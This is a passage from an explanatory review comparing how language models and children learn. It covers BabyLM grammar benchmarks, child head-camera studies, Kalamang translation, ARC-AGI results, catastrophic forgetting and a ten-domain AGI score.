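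In 2023 and 2024, entrants could train a model on the same text any number of times. In 2024, entries that used more compute did better, and the organisers judged it implausible that a child hears every sentence hundreds of times. Since 2025 they have also limited total training, counting repeats, to 100 million words in Strict-Small and a billion in Strict, enough for ten passes through a corpus of the maximum size.

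### Choosing the grammatical sentence

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of *minimal pairs*, two sentences that differ in a single grammatical respect. An example of the type is "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" and "The keys to the cabinet is rusty". The model passes if

$$\log P(\text{The keys to the cabinet are rusty}) > \log P(\text{The keys to the cabinet is rusty})$$

The singular noun "cabinet" is next to the verb and would mislead a model that relied only on neighbouring words. The test uses pairs because the probability of a sentence depends on much besides grammar. Length and rare words lower it, for example, but the two sentences here share nearly all their words, so those influences largely cancel out. The model also doesn't have to understand a question, so this is the less demanding of the two formats that Hu and Frank compared.

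BLiMP has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 constructions, and guessing scores 50%. The human baseline comes from 20 paid participants, who each judged five pairs per construction. Individually they scored about 90%, and their pooled judgements scored 96%. Bazin and colleagues count a model as human-level if it scores about 90%, though they think the pooled score may be a more accurate standard.

| Learner | Words in training text | BLiMP score |
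|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 10 million | 80% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 100 million | 86% |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| Ten high-ranking entries, September 2026 | 10 million | 67–73% |
| Individual adults | | about 90% |

The lower scores in 2026 are probably due more to the rules than to the methods. GPT-BERT could be trained on the same text any number of times, and the 2026 entries are judged on their average across nine measures, only one of which is BLiMP. None of the 2025 winners that Bazin and colleagues reviewed beat GPT-BERT on BLiMP either.

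Unlike GPT-2, which only predicts the next word, most of the winners are trained at least partly to fill in blanks, and can use the words on both sides of each blank. ELC-BERT does this with a network in which each layer can use the output of all the layers below it. GPT-BERT is trained both to fill in blanks and to predict the next word. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) names AMLM hard decay as the winner of the 2025 Strict-Small track for language tasks. Its training blanks out easy words less often, so it trains more on hard ones. In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), the top two of 18 teams also used models that fill in blanks, while the third used one that predicts the next word.

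ELC-BERT, trained on 10 million words, outperformed a GPT-2 trained on ten times as much text. This fits Patel's suggestion that human efficiency may depend heavily on what the brain tries to predict. But ELC-BERT learns by filling in blanks, which is an odd way to model a child, who has to produce sentences from beginning to end.

Ideas borrowed from child development have done less well. Sorting the text from simple to complex has not reliably helped, although sorting it by its effect on the model's predictions has. The organisers once ran separate tracks for models that also learned from pictures or from interaction with a second model. No picture model beat the organisers' baselines and no interactive model beat the text-only winners, so the organisers merged both tracks into the main ones in 2026. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes an interactive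 model whose best version scored 56% on BLiMP, against 72% for the baseline.

The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics says children learn language quickly because they learn physically and socially, for example by crawling towards new toys and pointing at whatever interests them. The BabyLM results are only weak evidence against that explanation, because a model trained on a fixed collection of captioned pictures cannot physically explore anything.

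### Grammar without knowledge of the world

On 8 September 2026, the model with the highest overall score on the public Strict-Small leaderboard was one designed by Qiushi Engine, an automated research system that planned and ran its own experiments. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare this model and an earlier one of their own with eight entries from other teams. The scores show that the models' abilities are uneven.

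In the *entity tracking* test, a model must work out the state of an object after a series of changes, such as where a key is after someone moves it from a drawer to a box. The ten models scored between 17% and 29%. GlobalPIQA's questions are about everyday physical actions. Half of the score comes from questions with four options and half from questions with two, so guessing would score 37.5% on average. The models scored 36% to 41%. On EWoK, a test of elementary world knowledge, both the interactive models of 2025 and their baseline scored close to chance.

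More text of the same kind may not fix this quickly. Even in grammar, Bazin and colleagues find that most of the learning happens within the first 10 million words, and that models trained on 100 million words do little better on the constructions that models trained on 10 million handle poorly. One plausible reason for the unevenness is that nearly every sentence gives practice in grammar, while a particular fact about keys and drawers may never come up.

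Frank's description of GPT-2 is therefore fair about meaning, but leaves out grammar. GPT-2 trained on 100 million words picks the grammatical sentence three times out of four.

BabyLM also measures how closely models resemble people. It scores how well a model's expectations predict the time people spend reading each word, and whether the model learns words in the same order as children. The entry with the best average on the seven language tasks, 53.6, averaged −3.7 on these two measures. The learning-order score is fragile, because in the dialogue experiment it depended on between one and five words, which can produce a zero or a strongly negative score by accident.

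### Recordings of real children

Text cannot show a model what a word refers to. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on video from a head-mounted camera that one child had worn at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network had no built-in knowledge of language. The footage totaled 61 hours, about 1% of the child's waking time according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Teaching AI to learn language like a human child*. PsyPost's *AI autonomously learns language through the experience of a single child* (2024) puts the training material at 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

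Training made the network's representation of each frame more similar to that of the words spoken at the time, and less similar to those of other utterances. In the test, the network received a word such as "ball" and had to choose the matching picture out of four. It was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So the meanings of some words can be learned just from what is in view when people say them. But the words in this test named visible objects, the pictures came from the same child's recordings, and the transcripts had already divided the speech into words.

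A larger collection has given a worse result. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of head-camera video from the BabyView project, which follows 31 children between 6 and 30 months old. They tested the models on about 3,700 two-way choices that used only words from the training transcripts. Guessing would score 50%, and the two kinds of model scored 53% and 51% on nouns and adjectives, and 54% and 50% on grammatical constructions. The better kind scored 69% on nouns and adjectives after training on a similar quantity of captioned photographs.

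Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to how rarely people describe what a child is looking at. Their measure of the match between words and pictures, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.92 for the captioned photographs but 0.01 for the children's video. The better model's overall score fell from 66.5% to 61.2% when they deliberately mismatched three quarters of the captions and photographs, and to chance when they mismatched all of them. Infants learn from poorly matched input, so they must use something these models miss. Lin and colleagues suggest gaze, pointing, and memory for things mentioned a while ago.

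The video did not help with language itself either. A fill-in-the-blank model scored 73% on syntax after training on only the BabyView transcripts, and 72% after further training with the video. These models were also tested differently from Vong's network. Lin and colleagues used realistic and cartoon images from outside the recordings, so some of the difference in results may come from how unfamiliar the images were.

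The densest recordings come from Princeton's First 1,000 Days project, which recorded video and audio in 15 homes for 12 to 14 hours a day. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, *Science*, November 2026) analyses eight of the children, with 6 to 27 million transcribed words each. The researchers trained a separate model for each child, on speech alone, in the order the child heard it. One part of the model learned to divide the sound into units of 20 milliseconds, and another learned to predict the next unit. They counted a word as learned once the model had confidently predicted its sounds at least 15 times.

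The models learned to distinguish an average of 37.5 of the 39 English speech sounds on the researchers' list. Their vocabularies, measured on a standard list of 649 words, grew at about the same time as the children's, with an average error of 22 days. Vocabulary growth depended heavily on the quantity of speech. For the child the paper calls Coral, a model given 30% of each day's speech learned only 80 of the words in two years, and one given 10% learned none.

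This is a remarkable result for models that began without any words, but the close match in timing shows less than it appears to. Raviv and colleagues adjusted the learning rate, the amount of repetition and the frequency of updates separately for each child. They also replaced the noisy recordings with clean synthetic speech generated from the transcripts. Most importantly, the children's scores came from parents' reports of which words they understood, while the models only had to predict how a word would sound, so a model could succeed with "cup" without connecting the word to anything one drinks from.

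The models also needed repeated exposure to the same speech. At the end of each day they replayed speech from earlier days, favoring recent speech, to imitate how sleep consolidates memory. Coral's model learned poorly from one to five exposures and needed 25 to 30. She heard about 10 million words a year, so her model processed 250 to 300 million. We don't know whether a sleeping brain does anything comparable, and the answer affects how efficient we should consider these models.

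### The argument about innate grammar

This bears on an older dispute about whether children are born with constraints on which grammars they will consider. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A rule that moved the first "is" would give "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Short questions such as "Is the dog hungry?" fit both rules, and children rarely hear the longer questions that would distinguish them, yet they settle on the right rule. Noam Chomsky concluded that children are born with such constraints, an argument known as the *poverty of the stimulus*.

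Small language models seem to offer a way to test whether learning syntax requires built-in grammar. If a model with no built-in grammar learns the syntax that a child learns, from input no richer than a child's, then built-in grammar is not necessary for learning that syntax from that input. Children might still have built-in grammar, even if they could learn the syntax without it.

The condition on built-in grammar is the easiest to accept. These networks have general preferences for some patterns over others, but no rules about clauses or verbs. Written text does help them by marking where words begin and end, which Raviv's models and real babies have to learn.

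The training input is harder to defend as comparable to a child's. Ten passes through 100 million words is a lot more exposure than a five-year-old has had, and the content doesn't much resemble what a child hears. The 2024 winner trained on equal parts of the BabyLM corpus, educational web pages and text written by a language model, so only about 19% of its material was speech and 10% was speech to children.

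The content of the training text seems to make little difference. GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP after training on 4.3 million words of conversation with children as it did after training on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learn differently from children, for whom the kind of speech should matter. That inference is weak, as they partly concede. Children of the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people, hear very little speech addressed to them and still learn to talk.

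The argument fails for now because the models have not reliably learned the constructions that Chomsky's case rests on. Those constructions are rare, whereas BLiMP mostly covers grammar that any large sample of English illustrates. GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on PoSH-Bench, a set of minimal pairs built around the rare constructions. It was barely above chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help. Other networks trained on conversations with children also failed to follow the main-clause rule. In 2023 the organisers tested whether models generalise from surface patterns, such as whether "the" comes before "a", or from grammatical ones, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". Most entries tended to use the surface patterns.

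Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first BabyLM round that models can learn robust linguistic generalisations from human-scale data, though not yet by psychologically plausible means. Bazin and colleagues stress that the results neither refute the poverty of the stimulus argument nor show that innate grammar is necessary. These conclusions are compatible, because much ordinary grammar can be learned without built-in rules, which is more than many linguists would once have accepted, but the cases at the centre of the dispute remain open.

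### Whether the same score means the same knowledge

Passing a minimal-pair test may also require less than knowing the rule. People can reject a bad sentence on its own, whereas the model only has to find it less probable than its twin. To get a judgement of a single sentence from a model, researchers have to remove the effects of length and word frequency. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, a review from June, describes one such correction:

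$$\text{SLOR}(S) = \frac{\log P_m(S) - \log P_u(S)}{|S|}$$

The probability a language model gives to a sentence can be corrected for the sentence's length and how common its words are. In 2017, a network's corrected scores had a correlation of 0.53 with people's ratings of how natural sentences sounded. By 2026, GPT-4o reached a correlation of 0.89 when asked for ratings directly. So models can judge single sentences, but GPT-4o was trained on vastly more language than any child has heard.

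Lappin mainly concludes that LLMs match people on many linguistic tasks but handle the material differently. For example, when people read a passage before rating a sentence, their ratings drift towards the middle of the scale. A picture has almost no such effect on people, presumably because they can ignore it, but it shifts the ratings of vision-language models just as a passage shifts people's. Another difference is that models have perfect access to everything in the context window, so they beat people on deeply nested sentences, where people lose track of the subject.

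Lappin also reports a comparison of stories that people and five models wrote for sequences of film images. The human stories scored 0.50 for coherence, and the models' stories scored 0.32 to 0.45. With a more detailed prompt, the best model scored within 0.02 of the human stories. The human stories were much less predictable. When Qwen3-VL predicted each next word, its uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 14 words for the human stories, compared with three or four for the other models' stories. This could mean that people are more original, as Lappin suggests, or only that language models can easily predict each other's prose.

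These differences count against using an LLM as a theory of how children learn, but not against using one to show what is learnable without built-in grammar. That argument depends only on what the learner started with, its input and what it learned.

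## Learning something new after training

The children in these recordings kept learning after the cameras stopped, but a language model usually doesn't learn after release because its weights stay fixed. Before the model can use anything that comes up later, such as why a company pays one supplier late, someone has to supply the information as input or train the model again.

### The window, the notes and the weights

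The quickest way to give a model new information is to put it in the context window, where in-context learning happens. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had room for a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. The information is available only while it stays in the window, and a new session starts without it. A long context also takes up memory because the model stores intermediate results for every token. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, these results take up about 131 kilobytes per token, so a 50,000-token manual needs 6.6 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model's weights.

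A harness can instead keep notes or documents outside the model, search them, and copy the relevant passages into the window, which is called *retrieval*. The store can be any size, costs little, and lasts until someone deletes it. But if the search misses a note, the model works without it. *What LLMs lack*, an opinion piece on a web forum, calls retrieval a hack because it brings back only text, from which the model has to work everything out again. Still, keeping earlier text available can help a lot. In OpenAI's own run, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when the harness kept its reasoning between moves and summarised older material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

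Changing the weights leaves the context window free, and the change lasts until the next round of training. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token and reading takes about two, so one training pass over a manual uses as much computation as reading it three times. If the model would otherwise read the manual thousands of times, training could easily use less computation overall, even with many passes. But training on new material can damage what the model learned earlier.

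### Kalamang from one book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has almost no written texts, so models can have learned almost nothing of it in pretraining. Its 500-page grammar book was written for linguists rather than learners. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues gave models material from the book, along with a word list and sample translations, and asked them to translate between English and Kalamang. A linguist who didn't speak the language did the same task with the same materials.

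They scored the translations with chrF, which measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. Their system scored 45.8 when translating into Kalamang, and the linguist scored 57.0. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take the whole book as input, scored 59.1 in 2024. Gemini did about as well as the linguist using a book of about 100,000 words, roughly what a child in a very talkative home hears in three days.

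Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), however, say in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* that the same work showed models falling short of the human. The two accounts may rest on different measures, since 59.1 is an overlap score for one direction of translation. The human result is also uncertain. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that the test sets had only 50 short, easy sentences each, that the human may have learned from the test as it went on, and that in the Gemini study the human rated both their own translations and the model's.

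Aycock and colleagues also tested which part of the book helps. They split it into examples (translated sentences and words, about a fifth of the text) and grammatical explanations, and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used a stricter score that also reflects word order.

| Material in the context window | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
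| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Separate word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |

On their own, the explanations doubled the model's score, but they helped little or not at all when the model also had the examples. For translating into Kalamang, a word list alone helped almost as much as the examples. More material could also lower the score. Using all the book's example sentences without the word pairs gave a score of 26.6 into Kalamang, while a selection about a twentieth as long gave 38.9, which is a good argument for retrieval.

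Results are similar for other languages. Shaw and colleagues tested models on Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers, mostly in north-east Nigeria, but little digital text. Example sentences again helped most, and the grammar book was not enough by itself. The models were better at conveying meaning than at producing natural sentences.

Later work suggests that newer models can follow grammatical rules, up to a point. Petty and colleagues invented pairs of languages, which no model can have seen, and gave GPT-5 the rules linking them. One rule in their illustration, for English and Japanese, is

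$$VP \to \langle VB\ NP,\; NP\ VB \rangle$$

A verb phrase has the verb before the object in English and after it in Japanese, so "open the box" becomes "hako wo akemasu", literally "box open". GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand rules that a human language would need, and dropped noticeably on sentences longer than 20 words. The decline with length is partly because a single wrong word fails the whole sentence. A model that gets each word right 98% of the time would translate 82% of ten-word sentences perfectly, but only 45% of forty-word ones. This effect doesn't explain why larger grammars are harder.

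Working documents are harder still. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 sets of new material, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for a drone delivery system, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, although its context window contained everything it needed. Without the material, a model solved less than 1%. Many failures came from ignoring what was in the window. Each task has almost 17 marking criteria on average, so an ordinary reader might not do well either. By December 2026, GPT-5.1 was some way behind the frontier.

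### Rules from a few coloured grids

François Chollet, who defined intelligence as efficient learning, designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI) to measure it. Each task usually has about three example pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to delete everything but the largest shape. Every cell must be right, and the solver gets two attempts. Each task has its own rule, and solving it requires only ideas that children have by about the age of four, such as objects and counting.

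ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its tasks have more rules, and these often depend on one another or on context. The scores in the table come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) and, from July 2026, from the leaderboard of ARC Prize, which runs the test. The December result comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

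| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARChitects (competition) | 53.5% | |
| November 2025 | NVARC (competition) | | 24.0% |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 54.2% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | 84.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model (competition) | | 91.25% |
| | Average person tested | 77% | 60% |

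ARC Prize entries run on limited hardware and are tested on hidden tasks. The 2026 winning system used open-source AI and worked without internet access, according to its team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

The 100% often reported as human performance is a panel's score. Each ARC-AGI-2 task was solved by at least two people, while the average participant solved 60% of the tasks. The 77% for ARC-AGI-1 is the average for online workers on its public tasks. Frontier models therefore now beat the average person at inferring these rules from the same few examples.

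Models may need a great deal of reasoning to solve a new task. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes one puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning and Gemini 3 Deep Think solved with 138,000. The cost has fallen, though. OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 per task on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024, and GPT-5.2 Pro cost about $12 a year later.

### Whether earlier training deserves the credit

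A model that works out a rule from three examples has already been pretrained on trillions of tokens. In Chollet's formula, this pretraining is part of $P$, what the learner had before it started the task, and a large $P$ makes the same result less impressive.

Some of this preparation was for ARC itself. The test represents colours as numbers, and Chollet and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They infer that its training data contained plenty of ARC material, but cannot tell how much it helped. Vahdati and colleagues add that the 2025 competition winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial practice examples to reach 24%.

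Petty and colleagues found that earlier training affected performance even on a test nobody could have practised for. When they changed only the alphabet of the invented target language, GPT-5 did best with Latin letters, worse with Cyrillic, worse again with Hebrew, and very badly when the Hebrew had vowel marks. A learner that used only the rules it was given should have done about equally well with each.

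Small models trained from scratch can solve ARC puzzles without pretraining on the internet. CompressARC, with 76,000 weights, starts from random numbers for each puzzle and learns from that puzzle alone. It solved at least 20% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million weights, repeatedly revises its answer and reached 45% and 8% on the same benchmarks. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports about 76% and 17% for a model with 75 million weights trained only on ARC data. Training and testing together took little more than four hours on one processor. Faisal reports 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 for another model of about the same size. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program searches for short rules that reproduce the examples, and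 it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

But none of these systems could translate a sentence of Kalamang, and they too have a large $P$, which their designers supplied. Cognizant's researchers gave their model the row and column of each cell, and trained it on recoloured, rotated and reflected copies of the puzzles, so it didn't have to discover that a rule usually still holds after such changes. Case and Danger built in detectors for the kinds of pattern that people notice early in life.

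Preparation can't explain everything, because each hidden task has its own rule. Vahdati and colleagues argued in early 2026 that the drop in scores between the two versions of the test showed a basic limit on models' ability to combine rules. GPT-5.2 Pro did lose 36 points between them, but GPT-6.2 loses fewer than three. ARC-AGI-2 had been out for 20 months by then, so developers had time to train on similar puzzles. Even if that training explains the improvement, a limit that practice could remove was not very basic.

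Frontier models seem to have become efficient at learning things that resemble what they have already learned. People are like this too, and the human score in Kalamang came from a linguist rather than a random adult. Models and people differ in how much they had to learn before they could learn this efficiently.

### Why new lessons damage old ones

People keep adding to what they know for decades. This is difficult for a neural network because training on new data damages earlier knowledge, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. It happens even in a model small enough to work through by hand.

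Suppose a model predicts how many days a company takes to pay a supplier. Its prediction is the sum of a weight $s$, shared by all suppliers, and a weight for the particular supplier, $a$ for Alder or $b$ for Birch. All three weights start at zero. The company pays Alder after 30 days, so training has to make $s + a = 30$. Each training step changes $s$ and $a$ equally, so both end at 15.

Now train the model only on Birch, which the company pays after 60 days. The prediction starts at $s + b = 15 + 0 = 15$, which is 45 too low. Training again divides the correction equally:

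$$s = 15 + 22.5 = 37.5, \qquad b = 0 + 22.5 = 22.5$$

The prediction for Birch is now correct. But the prediction for Alder has become $37.5 + 15 = 52.5$ days, although Alder itself hasn't changed and the model had no new data about it.

The model has enough weights for both facts, since it gets both right with $s = 30$, $a = 0$ and $b = 30$. It forgot because the lessons came one after the other and shared a weight. The shared weight also helped, by giving the model a first guess about Birch before it was trained on any Birch payments. Nearly everything in a language model shares weights with something else, which helps the model generalise but makes it hard to change one fact alone.

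One remedy is *replay*, which mixes old lessons with new ones. After one more lesson on Alder and one on Birch, the toy model's prediction for Alder is 35.6 days, and further rounds bring it to 30. Replay works, but it requires keeping the old data and training on it again. Pretraining avoids the problem in much the same way, by mixing its subjects.

Another remedy protects the weights that matter most for old knowledge. *Elastic weight consolidation*, from 2017, adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

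$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\right)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is its value before the new lesson, $F_i$ estimates how important it is to the old task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a strong penalty holds $s$ and $a$ at 15, training has to raise $b$ to 45, and both predictions are right. But every lesson leaves fewer weights free to change. Developers can also freeze the whole model and train a small set of extra weights. The old knowledge then stays intact as long as the extra weights can be switched off, but training a separate set for each lesson does not combine the lessons.

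### What researchers have tried

The Kalamang experiment directly compares learning from the context window with learning through the weights. Aycock and colleagues put the book's 1,200 or so example sentences in the context window of Llama 3.1 8B, and it scored 7.3 translating into Kalamang. When they trained a version of the same model on those sentences, it scored 18.5 with no Kalamang in the window. Translating into English, the two methods tied at about 23. So a small model that makes poor use of a long window can still learn from the same data through its weights. Gemini scored 26.6 into Kalamang with the sentences in its window, so the advantage of training may not hold for stronger models.

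Two later projects also used Kalamang, with about 50,000 tokens from the grammar book. *Cartridges* (2025) replaces a long text with a compact trained substitute, which the model loads instead of reading the text again. A manual would then take up far fewer gigabytes, and the model's own weights need not change, so earlier learning isn't lost. *SIEVE* (2026) puts the material into the weights. It first breaks the text into units, such as a group of word translations, a grammar rule or an example sentence, so that training can focus on the units relevant to each question.

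The best entries in the 2024 and 2025 ARC competitions changed their weights during the test by training briefly on the examples in each puzzle before answering it, a method called *test-time training*. This is real learning, but it need not last. CompressARC, for instance, starts afresh with every puzzle, so it is no better at the hundredth than at the first. SOAR, another system from 2025, accumulates learning by training a language model on records of the model's own attempts to write programs that solve the puzzles. This improved the performance of open models on ARC-AGI-1 by up to 52%, but SOAR still practises only one kind of task.

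Few studies compare models with people. The closest comparison is probably Raviv and colleagues' study of speech, in which the models' vocabularies kept pace with the children's only when the models replayed speech from earlier days.

The relevant test for a model working as a company's clerk would be whether, after a month of processing invoices, it is better at the job and no worse at anything else. Developers mostly avoid this test by training a new model on old and new data together, and relying on notes until it is released. Not everyone counts notes as learning, and one index of general intelligence gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories.

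### A man who could not form new memories

In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy. The operation reduced his seizures but left him with *anterograde amnesia*, the inability to form new lasting memories. He kept his language, most of his early memories and an above-average IQ. He could follow a conversation and reason about it, but soon afterwards he forgot that it had taken place. The psychologist Brenda Milner studied him for decades and had to introduce herself each time they met.

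Molaison's case is a strong objection to the argument that a system with fixed weights can't really think. He plainly could think, so reasoning within an hour doesn't require memories that last until the next day. His case also shows the value of such memories, since he could not live independently or build on what he had understood about a problem the day before.

Molaison learned normally for 27 years before his operation and afterwards reasoned with what he had learned, as a model reasons with what it acquired in pretraining. His case therefore does not show that intelligence can develop without lasting memories.

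A model has some advantages over Molaison. He could keep a number in mind for several minutes if he concentrated, but lost it when he was distracted. A model can hold a million tokens in its context window and can reread a hundred pages of notes in seconds before each task. Its developers can also retrain it, whereas nobody could restore his hippocampus.

He was better off than a model in another way, because his brain could still learn skills. Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, which is awkward for anyone at first. He made fewer mistakes over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done the task before. He retained the skill without any notes. A model with fixed weights and an empty context window would make as many mistakes on the third day as on the first.

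## Completeness: listing human cognitive abilities and scoring a system on them

Henry Molaison kept his above-average IQ because IQ tests barely measure the ability he had lost. A machine may also have gaps that common tests miss. To find them, researchers need a list of human mental abilities and a test for each. A system is complete to the degree that it reaches human level across the list.

Completeness differs from *generality*, the range of tasks a system can handle, because many tasks require the same few abilities. Translating a letter, summarising a contract and drafting a speech all depend mostly on reading and writing. Completeness also differs from peak skill, because a model that already has full marks for mathematics does not become more complete by winning a mathematics olympiad.

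OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd contrasts their list of ten abilities with an earlier definition that vaguely required "a wide range" of tasks.

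### The jagged profile

*Jagged Intelligence*, a 2026 essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in The Yale Review, describes models that excel at some problems and fail surprisingly at similar ones. In one example problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The total is 190, and the size of the five kiwis is irrelevant. Researchers at Apple found that all the models they tested did substantially worse when problems contained irrelevant details like this.

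Those models are from 2025 or earlier, but AI developers still use the idea. According to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), the head of Google DeepMind said in February that developers must fix jaggedness before they reach AGI. His company's model had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet such models still made mistakes in elementary mathematics.

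A model can even be uneven on a single question, answering it correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a 544-prompt test of this (Kelly, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). The test checks whether a model answers simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). This standard is demanding, because a model with a 95% chance of being right on each attempt has only about a 60% chance of being right ten times in a row.

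### How even are people?

Mitchell contrasts this with people, for whom skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things. Psychologists also find that people who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on others, a pattern they call the *positive manifold*. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) takes this pattern as a reason to expect balanced abilities from any general intelligence.

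But one person's abilities can still be uneven, even when those abilities are correlated across people. Suppose two abilities each follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. Someone ahead of 98% of people in the first would typically be ahead of about 84% in the second, and roughly one such person in eight would be below average in the second. Specific learning disorders are a more obvious case. A person with dyslexia may reason as well as anyone and still find reading slow and difficult.

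Some of the apparent evenness of human abilities also comes from how the tests are scaled. If researchers scale every test so that the average person scores 100, the average person's profile will be flat whatever the tests measure. If they scaled the tests to the average language model instead, people's profiles would look uneven, with very low scores for knowledge of Finnish contract law and very high scores for remembering what happened a few days ago.

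Correlations between abilities don't distinguish people from models either. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which many abilities of AI systems rose with pretraining compute. A model that is ahead of other models in one ability is therefore probably ahead in others, but all of them may still be jagged by human standards.

People have weak spots too, so the difference is one of degree. But hardly anyone who can solve olympiad problems is confused when a word problem mentions that five of the kiwis are small, and people who forget every conversation by the next day are rare enough to become well-known medical cases.

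### Ten domains from intelligence testing

Hendrycks and colleagues base their list on *Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory*, which summarises more than a century of research on intelligence tests. The theory rests on *factor analysis*, in which researchers give many tests to many people and look for groups of tests on which the same people do well. For example, if people who are good at repeating digits backwards are also good at keeping a list of letters in mind, a common ability, working memory, may explain both results.

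The theory arranges abilities in three levels. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed are in the middle, and dozens of narrow ones, such as quickly scanning a picture for a path, are at the bottom. Almost all major IQ tests now follow this scheme, at least implicitly.

The AGI score has ten domains based on the broad abilities, each worth ten points out of 100.

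| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
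| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Memory storage is the only domain in which both models scored zero. Its tasks, like much clerical work, depend on remembering what happened earlier. Examples include summarising the ending of a novel that the user shared the day before and formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week.

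A single weakness can lower several of the ten scores. GPT-5 lost 43 points, at least 16 of them for sight and hearing, which the framework tests in their own domains and again under working memory. Poor vision may also have lowered its reasoning score. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text. Khoja also helped develop the AGI score.

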